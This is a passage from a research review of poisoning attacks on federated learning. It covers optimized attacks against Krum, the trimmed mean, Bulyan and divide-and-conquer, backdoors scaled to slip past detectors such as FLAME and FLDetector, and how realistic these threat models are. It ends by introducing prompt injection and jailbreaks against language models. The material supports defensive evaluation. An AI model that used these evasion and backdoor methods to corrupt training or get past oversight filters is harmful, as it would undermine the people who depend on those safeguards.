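If honest training would raise a parameter from 3.0 to 3.2 and the attack makes it 2.9 instead, that parameter adds 0.3 to the total. Where honest training would lower a parameter, the attacker gains by raising it.

The signs matter a great deal against some rules. Fang and colleagues also tried an undirected objective, which measured only how far w′ lay from w. They tested it and the directed objective on MNIST with logistic regression, a simple classifier, and an attacker who could see everything. With the trimmed mean, the error rate was 12% without an attack, 10% with the undirected attack and 52% with the directed one. The undirected pushes probably cancelled out over the rounds, as errors in honest updates do. Both attacks worked against Krum, with error rates of 87% for the undirected attack and 80% for the directed one.

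### Tailoring the attack to Krum

Against Krum, the attacker only has to make the server choose a malicious contribution. In this set-up clients send their whole retrained model instead of the changes, which makes no difference to the rules. The attacker builds its model as

malicious model = current model − λ × s

The attack shifts every parameter by the same amount λ in the direction opposite to the one honest training would move it. The attacker wants the largest λ at which Krum still picks the malicious model. It starts from a proven upper bound on that λ, runs Krum on its own computer, and halves λ until Krum picks the model.

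With 20 malicious clients out of 100, one sends the chosen model and the other 19 send near-copies of it. The near-copies lower the model's Krum score, as the identical copies did in the attack by Baruch and colleagues. Fang and colleagues make the copies differ very slightly because a server could easily spot identical ones.

All this assumes that the attacker can see the honest contributions. An attacker who cannot see them has the malicious clients train honestly first. The attacker then estimates the direction s from the average of the 20 resulting models, and runs Krum on those 20 models plus the malicious one. The estimate is imperfect but good enough. In a test with 100 clients and the trimmed mean, it got the direction right for 76% of the parameters.

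### Tailoring it to the trimmed mean

In the best attack against the trimmed mean, all the malicious clients send values below the lowest honest value if a parameter would otherwise rise, and above the highest if it would fall. The server discards all of these values, but the attack still works because the server also discards the same number of honest values from the other end.

In the seven-client example from the previous section, if the malicious client sends 0.45 instead of −99, the server drops 0.45 and 1.4 and averages the other five. The result is 0.92, the same as before, while the honest average is 1.0. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the server drops the 20 malicious values and the 20 highest honest ones, and averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. If honest values follow a normal distribution, that average is about 0.42 standard deviations below the honest mean,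 and the error favors the attacker in every round.

Fang and colleagues state that no other values do more harm under their objective. An attacker who cannot see the honest values sends a value three to four standard deviations from its estimated mean. That value has about a 90% or greater chance of lying beyond all 80 honest values. Fang and colleagues use the same attack on the median.

### What optimization added

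In the experiments, Fang and colleagues made 20 of 100 clients malicious and gave the clients different mixes of images. They compared their attack with two fixed attacks. In one, malicious clients sent random values drawn from the same range as the honest clients' values. In the other, malicious clients trained on wrongly labeled images. The table gives the error rates of a neural network on MNIST.

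| Rule | No attack | Random values | Wrong labels | Optimized, honest models hidden | Optimized, honest models known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

An operator who tested Krum with only the two fixed attacks would have found no damage. The optimized attack raised Krum's error rate from 11% to 75%, and the attacker needed little access to the honest models.

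Knowing the rule mattered more. When Fang and colleagues ran the attack designed for the trimmed mean against Krum, the error rate of the logistic regression model stayed at 14%. The attack designed for Krum raised the error rate under the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%.

The trimmed mean and the median have proven limits on their error for logistic regression, but an attacker with full knowledge still raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 12% to 52%. This result bears on the complaint that such attacks merely step outside the defenses' assumptions. Fang and colleagues explain that the proofs describe how the error shrinks as the data grow and leave out constant factors, so two limits that differ by a factor of a hundred count as the same.

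### Two repairs

The paper also proposes two repairs. Both need a small set of labeled examples kept by the server (100 images in the experiment). For each client, the server combines the contributions with and without that client's, then compares the two resulting models on its examples. Error-based rejection scores a client by how much its contribution raises the error rate. Loss-based rejection uses the loss instead, a finer measure that also reflects how confident the model was. The server drops the 20 clients with the worst scores and applies its usual rule to the rest.

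The table shows error rates for logistic regression on MNIST. In the last column, the attacker tailors the attack to the server's rule but cannot see the honest models.

| Rule | Repair | No attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | None | 14% | 72% |
| Krum | Error-based | 14% | 62% |
| Krum | Loss-based | 14% | 58% |
| Krum | Both | 14% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | None | 12% | 23% |
| Trimmed mean | Error-based | 12% | 21% |
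| Trimmed mean | Loss-based | 12% | 12% |
| Trimmed mean | Both | 12% | 12% |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean, but with Krum the error rate was still four times what it had been without an attack. This is likely because the attacker controls twenty clients that send nearly identical models, and the check tests clients one at a time. If the server leaves out the malicious model that Krum picked, Krum picks one of its 19 near-copies, so the result barely changes and the check finds that the client made no difference.

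The repairs could also make results worse, because a server that drops 20 clients on weak evidence drops honest ones too. Adding error-based rejection to the median raised its error rate under the trimmed-mean attack from 19% to 25%. No one had yet designed an attack against the repairs themselves, since the attacks in these tests targeted Krum and the trimmed mean.

### Searching for the largest change the server will accept

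Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, a conference paper from 2021, generalized the method so that it works against any rule. Their attacker starts from the mean m of the honest updates that it knows and adds a harmful direction p, scaled by a number γ:

malicious update = m + γ × p

The attacker wants to move the server's result as far as possible from m. Most robust rules sort or select updates, so their output does not change smoothly, and the standard methods for optimizing in many dimensions do not apply. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr therefore fix p and search only for the best γ. For each candidate, the attacker runs the rule and checks whether the attack gets through. An attack gets through Krum if the server picks a malicious update. It gets through Multi-Krum, which runs Krum repeatedly and averages the selected updates, if the server selects all the malicious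 ones.

Part of the gain comes from a more careful search. Suppose Krum would pick the malicious update for any γ up to 1.9, and the search starts at 4. Fang and colleagues halve γ each time, so they try 4, 2 and 1, then stop at 1. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr keep raising and lowering γ in smaller and smaller steps until it settles near 1.9.

The direction matters as well, and the best one depends on the task. They tried three:

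- the opposite of the honest mean
- the opposite of each parameter's sign, with every parameter moving by the same amount
- a move on each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation, so that the parameters on which honest clients disagree most move furthest

On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, the move based on standard deviations lowered the model's accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by about 15 each. On MNIST with Krum, pushing against the honest mean raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing against the signs lowered it by 24.1.

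An attacker cannot try all three directions on the real system, so it simulates the attack first. An attacker with 20 malicious clients trains them honestly, treats their 20 updates as a small federation, adds four malicious updates and tries each direction. In the experiments, the direction that did the most harm in the simulation also did the most harm in the real run.

### Four levels of knowledge

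An attacker can have four levels of knowledge, depending on whether it knows the server's rule and whether it sees the honest updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that an attacker with both the rule and the updates has little practical significance, but an operator can use such an attacker to measure the worst case. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates substitutes updates from training its own clients honestly, as before.

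An attacker who does not know the rule has nothing to run candidates against. For this case, they rely on the fact that robust rules generally remove updates that lie far from the others. The Min-Max attack picks the largest γ that satisfies

largest distance from the malicious update to any honest update ≤ largest distance between any two honest updates

Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a parameter. The largest difference between any two is 0.4. The attacker starts at the mean, 1.0, and lowers its value until it is 0.4 from the furthest honest value, 1.2, so it stops at 0.8. An honest client also sent 0.8, so a server that filters by distance cannot reject the malicious value and keep the honest one. All the malicious clients send 0.8 in every round.

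The Min-Sum attack uses a sum instead of the largest distance. The squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest updates must add up to no more than the largest such sum for any honest update. This simplifies to letting the malicious update lie as far from the honest mean as the most distant honest update does. In the example that distance is 0.2, so the attacker again stops at 0.8.

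Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as stricter than Min-Max, but which is stricter depends on the honest values. If four clients send 0.9 and one sends 1.4, the mean is again 1.0. Min-Max lets the attacker go no lower than 0.9, while Min-Sum allows 0.6. In their experiments, Min-Sum usually did more harm to Krum and Bulyan, and Min-Max did more to the trimmed mean.

### How much accuracy the attacks cost

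Their main experiments trained an AlexNet network on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. Without an attack, the model reached 66.9% accuracy under Bulyan, the rule that El Mhamdi and colleagues built to close Krum's loophole. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed.

| Attack | Uses the server's rule | Points lost, honest updates known | Points lost, honest updates hidden |
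|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 attack tailored to Krum | Yes | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| The shift from *A Little Is Enough* | No | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| New tailored attack | Yes | 45.6 | 34.6 |
| Min-Max | No | 35.5 | 40.6 |
| Min-Sum | No | 44.5 | 41.1 |

The paper's introduction presents losses of 11.8, 30.0, 45.6 and 44.5 points as results for an attacker who cannot see the honest updates. According to the paper's table, the attacker could see them in the runs that produced the last two figures. When the updates were hidden, the best new attack caused a loss of 41.1 points, compared with 30.0 for the older shift, so the improvement is smaller than the introduction suggests.

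Small gaps in the table mean little. Min-Max did better when the honest updates were hidden from the attacker, even though having less information should not help an attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who averaged three training runs, attribute such cases to chance differences between runs.

They point out that an operator could keep its rule secret. The last column suggests that secrecy would not have helped Bulyan, since the attacks that weren't tailored to its rule did more harm than the one that was. Krum was even weaker, and with the tailored attack, 5% malicious clients were enough to reduce the CIFAR-10 model to guessing.

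### How an enormous update got past the repairs

To attack error-based and loss-based rejection, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have the malicious clients send the mean of the honest updates plus an arbitrarily large vector, which requires no careful search.

For example, a server might combine values from ten clients, two of them malicious, using a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. The eight honest clients send values near 1, and the malicious ones send 1,000,000. To score the clients, the server first combines all ten values. The trimmed mean drops both malicious values and two honest ones, so the result is near 1. The server then leaves out one malicious client and combines the rest. The trimmed mean drops the other malicious value and three honest ones, so the result is again near 1. The result is also near 1 if the server leaves out an honest client instead.

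Under the trimmed mean, every client therefore seems to make almost no difference, so the scores don't help identify the malicious ones. The server still has to drop two clients, and it chooses them based on tiny differences between honest values. If one malicious client remains and the server averages the eight remaining values, the result is about 125,000.

In the experiments, this attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 96.1% to 11.9%, close to guessing among ten digits, whether or not the attacker could see the honest updates. However, the argument seems to depend on the server taking a plain average of the clients that pass the check. In the repair that Fang and colleagues describe, the server applies its robust rule to those clients, and a trimmed mean that still cut enough values from each end would remove the enormous ones. The experiment shows that the check by itself gives no protection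 against huge updates. It does not show how well the check would have worked combined with a robust rule, although Fang and colleagues had already found that it failed with Krum.

### Divide-and-conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then proposed a rule of their own, divide-and-conquer. They reasoned that a malicious update does serious harm only if it differs from the honest ones along some particular direction, so the server should look for that direction instead of measuring overall distance or checking parameters one by one. In each round, the server

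1. picks a random sample of the parameters (10,000 in their experiments) and ignores the rest for now
2. finds the direction v along which the clients' sampled updates vary most
3. gives each client a score, the square of its distance from the mean along that direction:

score(i) = ((uᵢ − mean) · v)²

4. drops the clients with the highest scores, as many as it assumes to be malicious, and averages the full updates of the others

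Suppose that ten of 50 clients shift every parameter by one standard deviation, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, and that honest values vary independently. On any single parameter, the malicious values look ordinary. But suppose the server adds up each client's deviations from the honest mean on all 10,000 sampled parameters and divides by 100, the square root of 10,000. An honest client's random errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1 in size, while a malicious client's total is 100. The mean over all 50 clients is then about 20, so malicious clients are about 80 away from it and honest ones about 20. Squaring these distances gives scores of roughly 6,400 and 400. The server does not need to know this direction beforehand, because the shared shift makes it the direction in which the clients vary most.

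The accompanying proof applies when honest clients draw on the same kind of data. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, the server can reliably separate them once their average lies about 5.5 standard deviations from the honest average. To stay below that distance in the example, the attacker would have to cut its shift from one standard deviation per parameter to about 0.055.

To test the rule, they used the same search for γ to build an attack against it. This attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest updates, but not which parameters the server will sample. The strongest attack on divide-and-conquer reduced the accuracy of the AlexNet model on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points. The strongest attack on Multi-Krum, which had the smallest worst-case loss of the older rules, reduced it by 36.8 points.

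The strongest attack on divide-and-conquer was the one Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed specifically against it. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, the one from *A Little Is Enough* by 3.0, and Min-Max by 3.5. If Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had tested their rule only with attacks that already existed, they would have reported about half the damage that their own attack caused. That attack was also the strongest on the three other combinations of model and data in which clients had similar data.

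### Where divide-and-conquer failed

The results were much worse on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's handwriting. The model reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack. When the attacker knew the honest updates, Min-Sum cut accuracy by 79.3 points to 7.3%, and the purpose-built attack cut it by 78.6 points. Honest updates from people with different handwriting do not point in a common direction, so the direction of greatest variation no longer exposes the attacker.

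When the attacker could not see the honest updates, accuracy fell by at most 12.7 points, to 73.9%. The trimmed mean, the best of the older rules by the same measure, kept 61.5%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider this kind of attacker more practical, and they name the case where the attacker can see the honest updates as a limitation of their rule. They also tried resampling, an existing technique meant to even out the differences between honest updates before the server filters them. It made the losses far larger, up to 79.1 points even when the honest updates were hidden.

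The first published attack to break divide-and-conquer appeared in the paper that introduced it. The rule's designers attacked it as hard as they could, so readers of the paper can tell under which conditions it holds up.

### Arguing that no attack can adapt

The effect of a poisoned round can last for many rounds after the attackers have gone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *FL-WBC* that it survives in combinations of parameters that honest training barely changes. In their defense, honest clients add random noise to those parameters while they train. An operator can combine this defense with a robust aggregation rule.

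In a section on adaptive attacks, Sun and colleagues give three reasons why such attacks cannot work. Attackers do not have the honest clients' data, on which the details of the defense depend. They cannot predict which clients the server will pick for the next round. Even if they knew both, they could not predict the random noise. Sun and colleagues conclude that "no effective attack can be adapted", but they did not try to build an adaptive attack. They tested only one existing attack, in which malicious clients train the model to mislabel chosen images.

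None of the three reasons is strong. Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attacks by Fang and colleagues all worked without the honest clients' data. An attacker can also simulate a randomized defense many times and choose an update that succeeds on average, without predicting the noise. Divide-and-conquer also depends on a random choice that the attacker cannot see, but the attack designed against it still did about twice as much harm as older attacks on CIFAR-10.

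An attacker could also adapt without predicting anything, by controlling enough clients to be picked in most rounds and renewing the attack's effect before it fades. In the experiments, attackers took part in each round with a probability of only 10%, and FL-WBC removed the effect of an attack within one round when clients had similar data and within five when they did not. Sun and colleagues did not test whether more frequent attacks would defeat it.

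### Attacks on the next generation of rules

By 2024, several newer rules had withstood the attacks from 2021. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked five of them, including centered clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed. The attack learns only one number, a scaling factor like γ, using the same kind of search in about five steps.

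To attack centered clipping, the attacker takes an honest update, shifts it in the direction opposite to its sign, and stops just before the distance τ at which the server would start to shorten it. With τ set to 10 and 10% of clients malicious, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66% to 11%. The shift from *A Little Is Enough* reduced it to 49%, and the attack by Fang and colleagues reduced it to 65%.

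Yang and colleagues describe the rule as limiting the length of each update. The original rule, from Karimireddy and colleagues, limits each update's distance from the previous round's result and combines this with momentum, so the numbers apply to a simplified version. The same trick might still work on the original, because the attacker can estimate the previous result from the change in the model that the server sends out.

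A smaller τ limits the attacker more. With τ at 0.1, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was 81% without an attack and stayed at 73% or higher with a fifth of the clients malicious. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy with the same setting was 12% even without an attack, because the setting also shortened the honest updates too much for the model to learn.

Yang and colleagues attacked the other rules with backdoors. Their attacker first trains an update that contains the backdoor, then moves it toward the honest mean just far enough to pass the filter. Most of these attacks use the limit from Min-Max, which is the largest distance between two honest updates.

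One target was FLAME, in which the server shortens long updates and then keeps only the largest group of updates that point in similar directions. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% of clients malicious, an earlier backdoor attack worked on 1% of the marked images and the new one on 95%. Accuracy on normal images stayed at 92%, the same as without an attack. Another target was MDAM, which uses momentum. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor against MDAM failed with 10% malicious clients but worked 99% of the time with 20%, if the attacker knew the rule and the honest updates.

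The third, FLDetector, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients that keep departing from the prediction. Yang and colleagues found this history too difficult to include in their optimization, so they used a general attack that needs no knowledge of the rule or the honest updates. FLDetector did not expose the attackers. With 10% malicious clients, the backdoor worked on 99% of marked images in Fashion-MNIST and 72% in CIFAR-10, with almost no change in normal accuracy.

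Divide-and-conquer was not among the five rules, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested it only against attacks that lower overall accuracy. So neither paper shows how it would do against a backdoor that the attacker has moved just inside the honest range.

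## Were the attacks realistic, and were the defenses tested fairly?

Most of the attacks described so far gave the attacker about a fifth of the clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who designed Min-Max and divide-and-conquer, later joined two Google researchers in arguing that nobody could plausibly control that many clients in a large system. Both also worked on a survey of 50 papers on defenses, which found that many of the tests were too easy. These criticisms are compatible, because a test can give the attacker far too many clients and still use a weak attack.

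### What share of the clients could an attacker control?

Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, or hijack other people's phones and evade malware scanners. It would then need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share of clients, but would probably control the server as well, and no aggregation rule protects against an attacker who controls the server.

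Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers who break into devices, and so can send any update, control at most 0.01% of clients. Attackers who only corrupt the data on devices need less access and might control 0.1%. For Gboard, these shares would be 100,000 and one million phones. At $25 each, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million, not including engineering.

Corrupting a device's training data is easier than controlling the device but does less harm, because the device's own software still computes the update. For example, if part of a model takes the larger of two numbers, the slope that training computes for that step is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who controls the device can report a million instead.

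The two percentages are informed guesses about what an attack would cost, based on surveys of the field and discussions among experts, some of them at a Google workshop. They were not measured from past attacks, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs such a system. But the estimates are so far from the figures in earlier attack papers that they could be off by a factor of ten without changing the argument.

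Earlier papers also had the server pick every client, or a fixed number of malicious ones, in each round. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the server instead picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round.

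Another of their calculations is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but that is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times running. An attacker who controls 20 of the 100 clients has at least one picked in a given round about 90% of the time, and in all five rounds about 61% of the time.

### How the rules held up at that scale

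Plain averaging matters most here because operators use it. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms. All of them offer averaging, but only three list a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on Purchase, a set of shopping records. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. The attacks aimed only to lower overall accuracy. With plain averaging, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

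| Task | No attack | Corrupted data, 0.1% of clients | Arbitrary updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, a loss of about 5 points from corrupted data and about 2 from arbitrary updates, and the paper does not explain the difference. The model still learns under either set of figures, and Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that averaging is far more robust in production than researchers had believed.

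That conclusion depends heavily on how they measure damage, which is by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. If the model reaches 80% in round 300 and collapses in round 301, its score is still 80%. Against averaging, their attacker sends an update scaled up by a factor as large as 10²⁰, which wrecks the model the first time the server picks a malicious client. An operator would probably notice the collapse and could restore a saved copy, but the model would collapse again the next time the server picked a malicious client.

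The number of clients per round matters too. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 picked per round, the server picks a malicious client in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves mention that production systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, the server would pick at least one malicious client in about 39% of rounds, and the attack would probably ruin a model trained with plain averaging within the first few rounds.

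The evidence for limiting the length of updates is much better. In norm-bounding, the server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ, then averages the updates. This caps each client's influence, much as centered clipping does. Shejwalkar and colleagues told their attacker the value of τ and built stronger attacks than those already published. At the shares of malicious clients they consider practical, no attack lowered the accuracy of norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean by more than about one point on any of the three tasks. When they ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, norm-bounding lost less than 5% accuracy, and Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none.

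The earlier drift calculation helps explain why. The drift leveled off at 20 standard deviations when a fifth of the clients were malicious, but at 0.1 standard deviations when 0.1% were.

Norm-bounding also takes little compute. It processes each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million comparisons per round for 5,000 clients. Even with 10% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean did worse than norm-bounding on FEMNIST. But norm-bounding is not safe at that share either. At 10%, the attack by Yang and colleagues on simplified centered clipping, which also only limits the length of updates, left accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to random guessing.

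None of this covers backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single malicious client made a model trained with plain averaging mislabel one chosen example every time.

### Where attackers can invent clients

The estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues state this assumption and add that a company whose system admits millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning.

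Not every operator has Google's means of checking devices. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, find that some poisoning research studies hijacked real devices, typically under 1% of clients, while the rest studies fake clients, typically over 10%. Fake clients are cheap because one computer can run many emulated phones and there is no malware scanner to evade. Mozaffari and colleagues think fake clients are a realistic threat to apps built on third-party code and to models trained on the users of a social network. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) also assumes fake clients and describes injecting large numbers of them as easy.

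Fake clients have no honest data, which makes it harder for them to imitate honest updates. Mozaffari and colleagues address this by having the attacker hijack a few real clients, train an image generator on their data, and give the generated images to the fake clients. *XFED* (2026) removes the need for a control server to coordinate hijacked clients, because each one computes a malicious update on its own.

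### How researchers tested 50 defenses

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed how 50 papers evaluated their defenses and identified six pitfalls.

| Pitfall | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| An easy dataset, above all MNIST | about 30% |
| Clients that all hold similar data | about 50% |
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% |
| No test with large numbers of devices | 76% |
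| Simplistic attacks, such as random values or flipped labels | about 40% |
| No accuracy figures for individual clients | 96% |

According to the abstract, 30% of the papers used only MNIST, but the table that classifies the papers lists about six of 50, or 12%. Around 35 of the 50 used MNIST, alone or with other data. The 30% may be MNIST's share of all the dataset choices that Khan and colleagues counted.

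To see how much these choices matter, they re-tested three defenses, starting with the trimmed mean. With 20% of clients malicious and the attack by Fang and colleagues, the trimmed mean lost at most two points of accuracy on MNIST when the clients used a fast training algorithm, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by up to 50%. A researcher who ran only that MNIST test would have concluded that the trimmed mean was robust, when the small loss was due to the task.

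How the experimenter divides the data among clients also affects the results. One common method creates groups of clients with nearly identical data. On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean had 75% accuracy under attack at this method's most uneven setting. With another method, which comes closer to real differences between users, it had 59%, and the stronger attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr lowered that to 51%. Without an attack, accuracy was about 85% with either method.

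Overall accuracy can also hide damage. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 data in which one class had ten times as many images as any other. Under attack, the model's overall accuracy was 48%, but its accuracy averaged across the ten classes was only 27%.

Testing with the slow algorithm exaggerates the danger of attacks, although Khan and colleagues present all six pitfalls as sources of false confidence in defenses. The slow algorithm needs many more rounds to train a model, which gives the attacker more time. On MNIST, the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds with the slow algorithm, and from 98% to 96% in 50 rounds with the fast one. Testing on small federations with a fifth of the clients malicious also exaggerates the danger, as Shejwalkar and colleagues complained.

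A test that exaggerates the danger can make a defense look useful, as happened with FedRecover, another of the three defenses. Once the operator has identified the malicious clients, FedRecover rebuilds the model without them. It estimates most of the honest clients' updates from stored records so they have less to recompute. On MNIST with the slow algorithm, it restored accuracy from 80% to 91%, against 92% before the attack. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it ended 11 and 19 points short. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with the same amount of communication reached about 80%.

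The survey's large-scale test has one of the pitfalls the survey itself identifies. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by more than 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with plain averaging and 50 clients per round. The attack by Fang and colleagues did serious damage with 20% of clients malicious and none with fewer than 2%. However, that attack is designed to get past robust rules, and an attacker who knows that the server only averages has no reason to use it. At 2%, about 64% of rounds include at least one malicious client, which could send an enormous update, and the experiment does not show what effect that would have.

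### An attack built for FLDetector

The remaining defense was FLDetector, which removes clients whose updates repeatedly differ from its predictions. Its designers tested it with the attack by Fang and colleagues, which is not simplistic but was not designed to fool FLDetector.

The server's prediction for a client is that client's last update plus a correction for how the model has changed since. Honest clients miss the prediction too, because their data vary. Khan and colleagues therefore have each malicious client compute its own prediction and send

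malicious update = predicted update + P

where P points in a harmful direction and is as long as the average miss.

Suppose that honest clients' updates typically differ from the server's predictions by 0.3, and that the server expects 1.0 from a malicious client. The client sends 0.7. If the correction is negligible, the server now expects 0.7, so the client sends 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.2. By the fourth round it is pushing the model the wrong way, although its updates have never differed from the predictions by more than a typical honest client's do.

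The table gives the results with 20% of clients malicious. The false rejection rate here counts honest clients, not single updates.

| Dataset | Slow algorithm: attackers missed | Slow algorithm: false rejection rate | Fast algorithm: attackers missed | Fast algorithm: false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
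| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Khan and colleagues also ran the attack with 5%, 10% and 15% malicious clients. Some attackers escaped in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and share of malicious clients, and all escaped in 20.

On MNIST with the slow algorithm, FLDetector removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones, which raised the attacker's share from 20% to 31%. Before Khan and colleagues adapted anything, FLDetector had caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, so the FEMNIST results provide no evidence about the new attack.

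These detection rates do not show how much the undetected clients reduce the model's accuracy. The threat model is also generous to the attacker. By default, Khan and colleagues let the attacker see every client's updates and make 20% of clients malicious, a share they chose because earlier papers used it.

However, FLDetector's weakness does not depend on that generosity. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that it often failed to identify attackers who used existing attacks. The multi-round consistency attack also defeats it by keeping each malicious client's updates consistent from round to round. FLDetector needs a steady record of each client, so Khan and colleagues consider it unsuitable for systems with millions of phones, where the server seldom picks the same client twice.

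### What papers mean by "adaptive"

Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, found that most papers on defenses already claimed to test an adaptive attacker but meant different things by the term. This makes their results hard to compare. Sun and colleagues, for instance, included a section on adaptive attacks but did not build an attack.

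In what Krauß and Dmitrienko call the classical version, the attacker adds a term to its training objective that penalizes the distance between its update and what the filter accepts, as Baruch and colleagues did for their backdoor. This works well against a filter that measures one thing. Against a filter with several checks, the attacker can add up the distances for all of them, but one may outweigh the others. For example, if the error on the attacker's own tasks is 10 and the distances for two checks are 1 and 0.0001, training will barely reduce the smaller distance, and the second check will catch the update.

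Krauß and Dmitrienko's "strong" adaptive attacker multiplies the distances, here by 10 and by 100,000, to match the largest term, so that every check counts equally in training. The attacker may also overwrite some of the malicious model's parameters with values from an honestly trained one. Krauß and Dmitrienko attacked nine existing defenses in this way and got past all of them.

A defense that withstood the classical attacker could therefore fail against the strong one, although both papers would report that it had survived an adaptive attack. Krauß and Dmitrienko then proposed a filter with six checks, chosen so that an attacker could not satisfy all of them at once. It caught the strong attacker in their tests, but they designed both the filter and the attacker.

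### Stating who the attacker is

The word "adaptive" describes how hard the attacker tries, but not how many clients it has or how it got them. A threat model has to cover both. If it states the attacker's share of clients and what it would take to get them, readers can spot an assumption such as 250 million hijacked phones. Stating what the attacker knows commits the researcher to using that knowledge in the test. If the attacker knows the defense's rule, a test in which clients send random values does not match the threat model, however many clients there are.

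A plausible share depends on the deployment:

| Deployment | How the attacker gets clients | Plausible share |
|---|---|---|
| Large phone app that checks devices | Breaks into phones | up to 0.01% |
| Large phone app that checks devices | Corrupts data on phones | up to 0.1% |
| App or platform that cannot keep out fake accounts | Emulates clients | over 10% |
| Banks or hospitals under contract | Breaks into a member's systems | one member or none |

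The operator of a large phone app can rely on the results for norm-bounding if it cares only about overall accuracy, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a plausible share of malicious clients using attacks tailored to the rule. An operator with open sign-up can't rely on those results, because an attacker could control a much larger share of its clients. Attacks that assume the attacker controls a fifth of the clients seem unrealistic for Gboard but are roughly realistic for that operator.

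Percentages are less useful for banks and hospitals, because in a federation of ten hospitals a single compromised member is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such a break-in unlikely, since members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems, so they did not simulate it. They tested only attacks in which some of the members' customers or patients supply false data, and these had no effect, even with plain averaging.

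## Did defenses for language models fail in the same way?

Research on image classifiers went through a similar cycle at about the same time as federated learning. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person barely notices, and several teams proposed detectors for such images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke all ten detection methods they studied by giving the attacker a suitable objective for each one. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), they asked later researchers to use strong attacks, to test on more than MNIST, and to report how many unaltered images a detector rejects as well as how many attacks it catches. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests, but often weak ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues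 (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, so they asked researchers to tune each attack carefully to the defense being tested.

A filter for lessons screens text, so the closest evidence comes from defenses for language models. These defenses deal with two threats. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse.

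### Twelve defenses

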